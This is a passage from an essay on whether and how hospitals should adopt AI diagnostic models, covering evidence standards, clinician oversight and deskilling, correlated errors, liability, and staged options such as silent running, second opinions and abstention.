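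Brady reports in *Nature editorial calls for scientific evidence validating medical AI* that the journal's editors want developers to validate AI to the same standard as drugs. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence* contrasts the trials expected of new medicines with a £10 billion NHS programme that relies on an AI triage tool for much of its benefit.

Holding every tool to that standard may be impractical. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert summit convened by the medical journal *JAMA*. It notes that a proper evaluation can cost more than developing the tool, and that a single tool might need several randomised trials to cover its different uses. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult followed more than 9,000 patients and was still too small to detect a modest benefit.

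The *Nature Medicine* editors also propose that the evidence should match the strength of the claim, a rule that is easier to apply. A company that says its model saves time would have to show that it does so without causing delays or harm. A company that says patients can safely use its model without a doctor would need evidence about patients' health. A few trials in clinics have already produced encouraging results. In one that Topol mentions, at a single eye centre, ophthalmologists reached the right diagnosis 92.2% of the time with AI and 75.4% without it.

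A second objection is that oversight may miss dangerous answers, which would affect the "bad advice accepted" term. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that the typical dangerous answer is plausible and confidently worded, so it is easy to accept and hard to discover afterwards. Hospitals may not notice the pattern either. Angus and colleagues found that proposed monitoring standards cover safety problems and compliance with procedures, but not whether patients do better. They quote Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, who doubted that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

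In the randomised trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, and the researchers concluded that physicians were not simply copying the model. The physicians may have been checking its output carefully, but they may also have ignored most of it, including most of its good advice.

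Oversight could also weaken over time. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, worries that clinicians will lose skills as AI takes over difficult diagnoses. If such a loss raised the hypothetical clinicians' own error rate from 10% to 12%, they would make more errors with the model (10.3% of cases) than they did before they had it (10%), even if they accepted only a tenth of its bad advice.

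Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, told the same meeting that doctors once feared young surgeons trained on keyhole operations would not know how to do open abdominal surgery in an emergency. Surgeons eventually learned to handle many of those emergencies without opening the abdomen. The comparison is reassuring only if AI improves enough to catch the errors that doctors can no longer catch, and a clinic can't count on that when deciding whether to adopt a model now.

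Large-scale use creates another risk because many doctors could repeat the same model's mistakes. Doctors working without a shared model make different mistakes, so a patient misdiagnosed by one may get the right diagnosis from another. If both consult the same model, the second opinion is no longer independent, and the model could miss the same disease in thousands of clinics on the same day. The average error rate would be the same as if the errors were scattered, but fewer people would be in a position to notice them. However, a developer that finds a shared fault can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a mistaken belief among doctors.

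An average can also hide unequal performance. In the headache study, GPT-5.2 was more likely to make unsafe triage recommendations for women than for men, and small models gave much worse advice in Hausa than in English. A hospital would therefore need to calculate each term separately for different groups of patients. Angus and colleagues warn about using tools with possible harms in places poorly equipped to detect those harms, but also that richer institutions tend to get new technology first. If a poor clinic waits for perfect evidence, it may avoid a bad tool, but it may also go without one that would have helped its patients.

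Finally, it is unclear who would be liable for a mistake. Angus and colleagues write that courts might hold a doctor, a hospital or a developer responsible when care that involved AI goes wrong. As the benefits become better established, doctors might also face claims for failing to use AI. These risks could affect the decision about use by changing how doctors behave. Doctors may accept more bad advice if they expect blame for overruling a model, or reject good advice if they expect blame for following it. Clearer rules would help, but they could still encourage either response.

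### Options between refusal and full use

A hospital that is unsure about these terms can measure some of them before any patient depends on the model. One way is to run the model silently during real care, with its output hidden, which the FDA's discussion paper calls "shadow deployment". Brodeur and colleagues recorded AMIE's management plans this way, without showing them to patients or clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes an international collaboration that promotes this kind of local evaluation.

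Silent running can show how often the model is right when the clinicians are wrong, and vice versa, if someone later establishes the true diagnoses. It can't show how much of the model's advice clinicians would accept. It also raises an ethical problem, because the model may correctly warn that a patient is in danger when nobody can see the warning, as may have happened with the young adult who died in Penda's control group. A hospital could have someone outside the treating team watch for the most urgent alerts, and decide in advance when that person should tell the clinicians.

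Another option is to use the model as an independent second opinion. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI judged each case separately, and a second person decided when they disagreed. Across ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. That was because people rarely gave up their own answer when the AI was right, whereas the second person, who had not already answered, tended to choose the right answer.

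Suppose the hypothetical clinic used this method for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs hospital care today. The clinician and the model would disagree about 185 of 1,000 patients. If the second clinician were right in 80% of those cases, the error rate would fall from 10% to 8.7%, but if they were right in less than 73%, it would rise. The method also requires a second clinician for nearly one patient in five, so it is of little use in a clinic with only one clinician.

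Restricting the model to certain conditions works best when the condition is already known. Utah could limit its pilot to repeat prescriptions because the patients already had a diagnosis. A hospital can't restrict a diagnostic model to tension headache, because nobody knows at the start which headaches are harmless. It can restrict the model to certain complaints or exclude patients with warning signs, as the AMIE study did, but then somebody has to ask about the warning signs first, and safety would depend on that person as much as on the model.

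Suppose the hypothetical model abstained when it was unsure, leaving those cases to the clinician, and so withheld half of its bad advice and a fifth of its good advice. Clinicians who accept 59% of bad advice would then misdiagnose 12.0% of patients, which is well below 15.5% but still worse than having no model.

It is also hard to know when a model should abstain. Unell and colleagues used staff ratings to predict which questions would lead to answers that users rejected. At a cautious setting, 88% of the flagged questions led to rejected answers. Another setting caught 99% of the rejected answers but probably flagged many good ones too. A hospital that wants a model to abstain before it makes dangerous errors would need records of those errors, not just of complaints.

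A hospital can combine any of these options with a staged release, giving the model to a few clinicians first and expanding only if the results are good enough. Angus and colleagues suggest a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of clinics start using a tool at different times, often in random order. The clinics still waiting serve as a comparison, so the hospital can separate the tool's effect from the effects of changes in season or patients.

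The rule of three gives a rough guide to how many patients each stage should include. If none of the first 250 patients were harmed, the true rate could still be 1.2%, so about 12 of the next 1,000 could be harmed. A hospital that would not accept 12 harmed patients should keep checking every decision before it takes effect until it has seen more patients. It should also set limits beforehand on missed emergencies, needless referrals and accepted bad advice, because people who have already paid for a tool may find reasons to keep using it.

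At least part of the count has to start again when the developer changes the model. A hospital could refuse updates to keep a version it has tested, but newer versions might be safer. A reasonable compromise is to run each new version silently beside the old one and compare them on patients whose diagnoses have since been confirmed, paying particular attention to the dangerous diseases that the old version caught.
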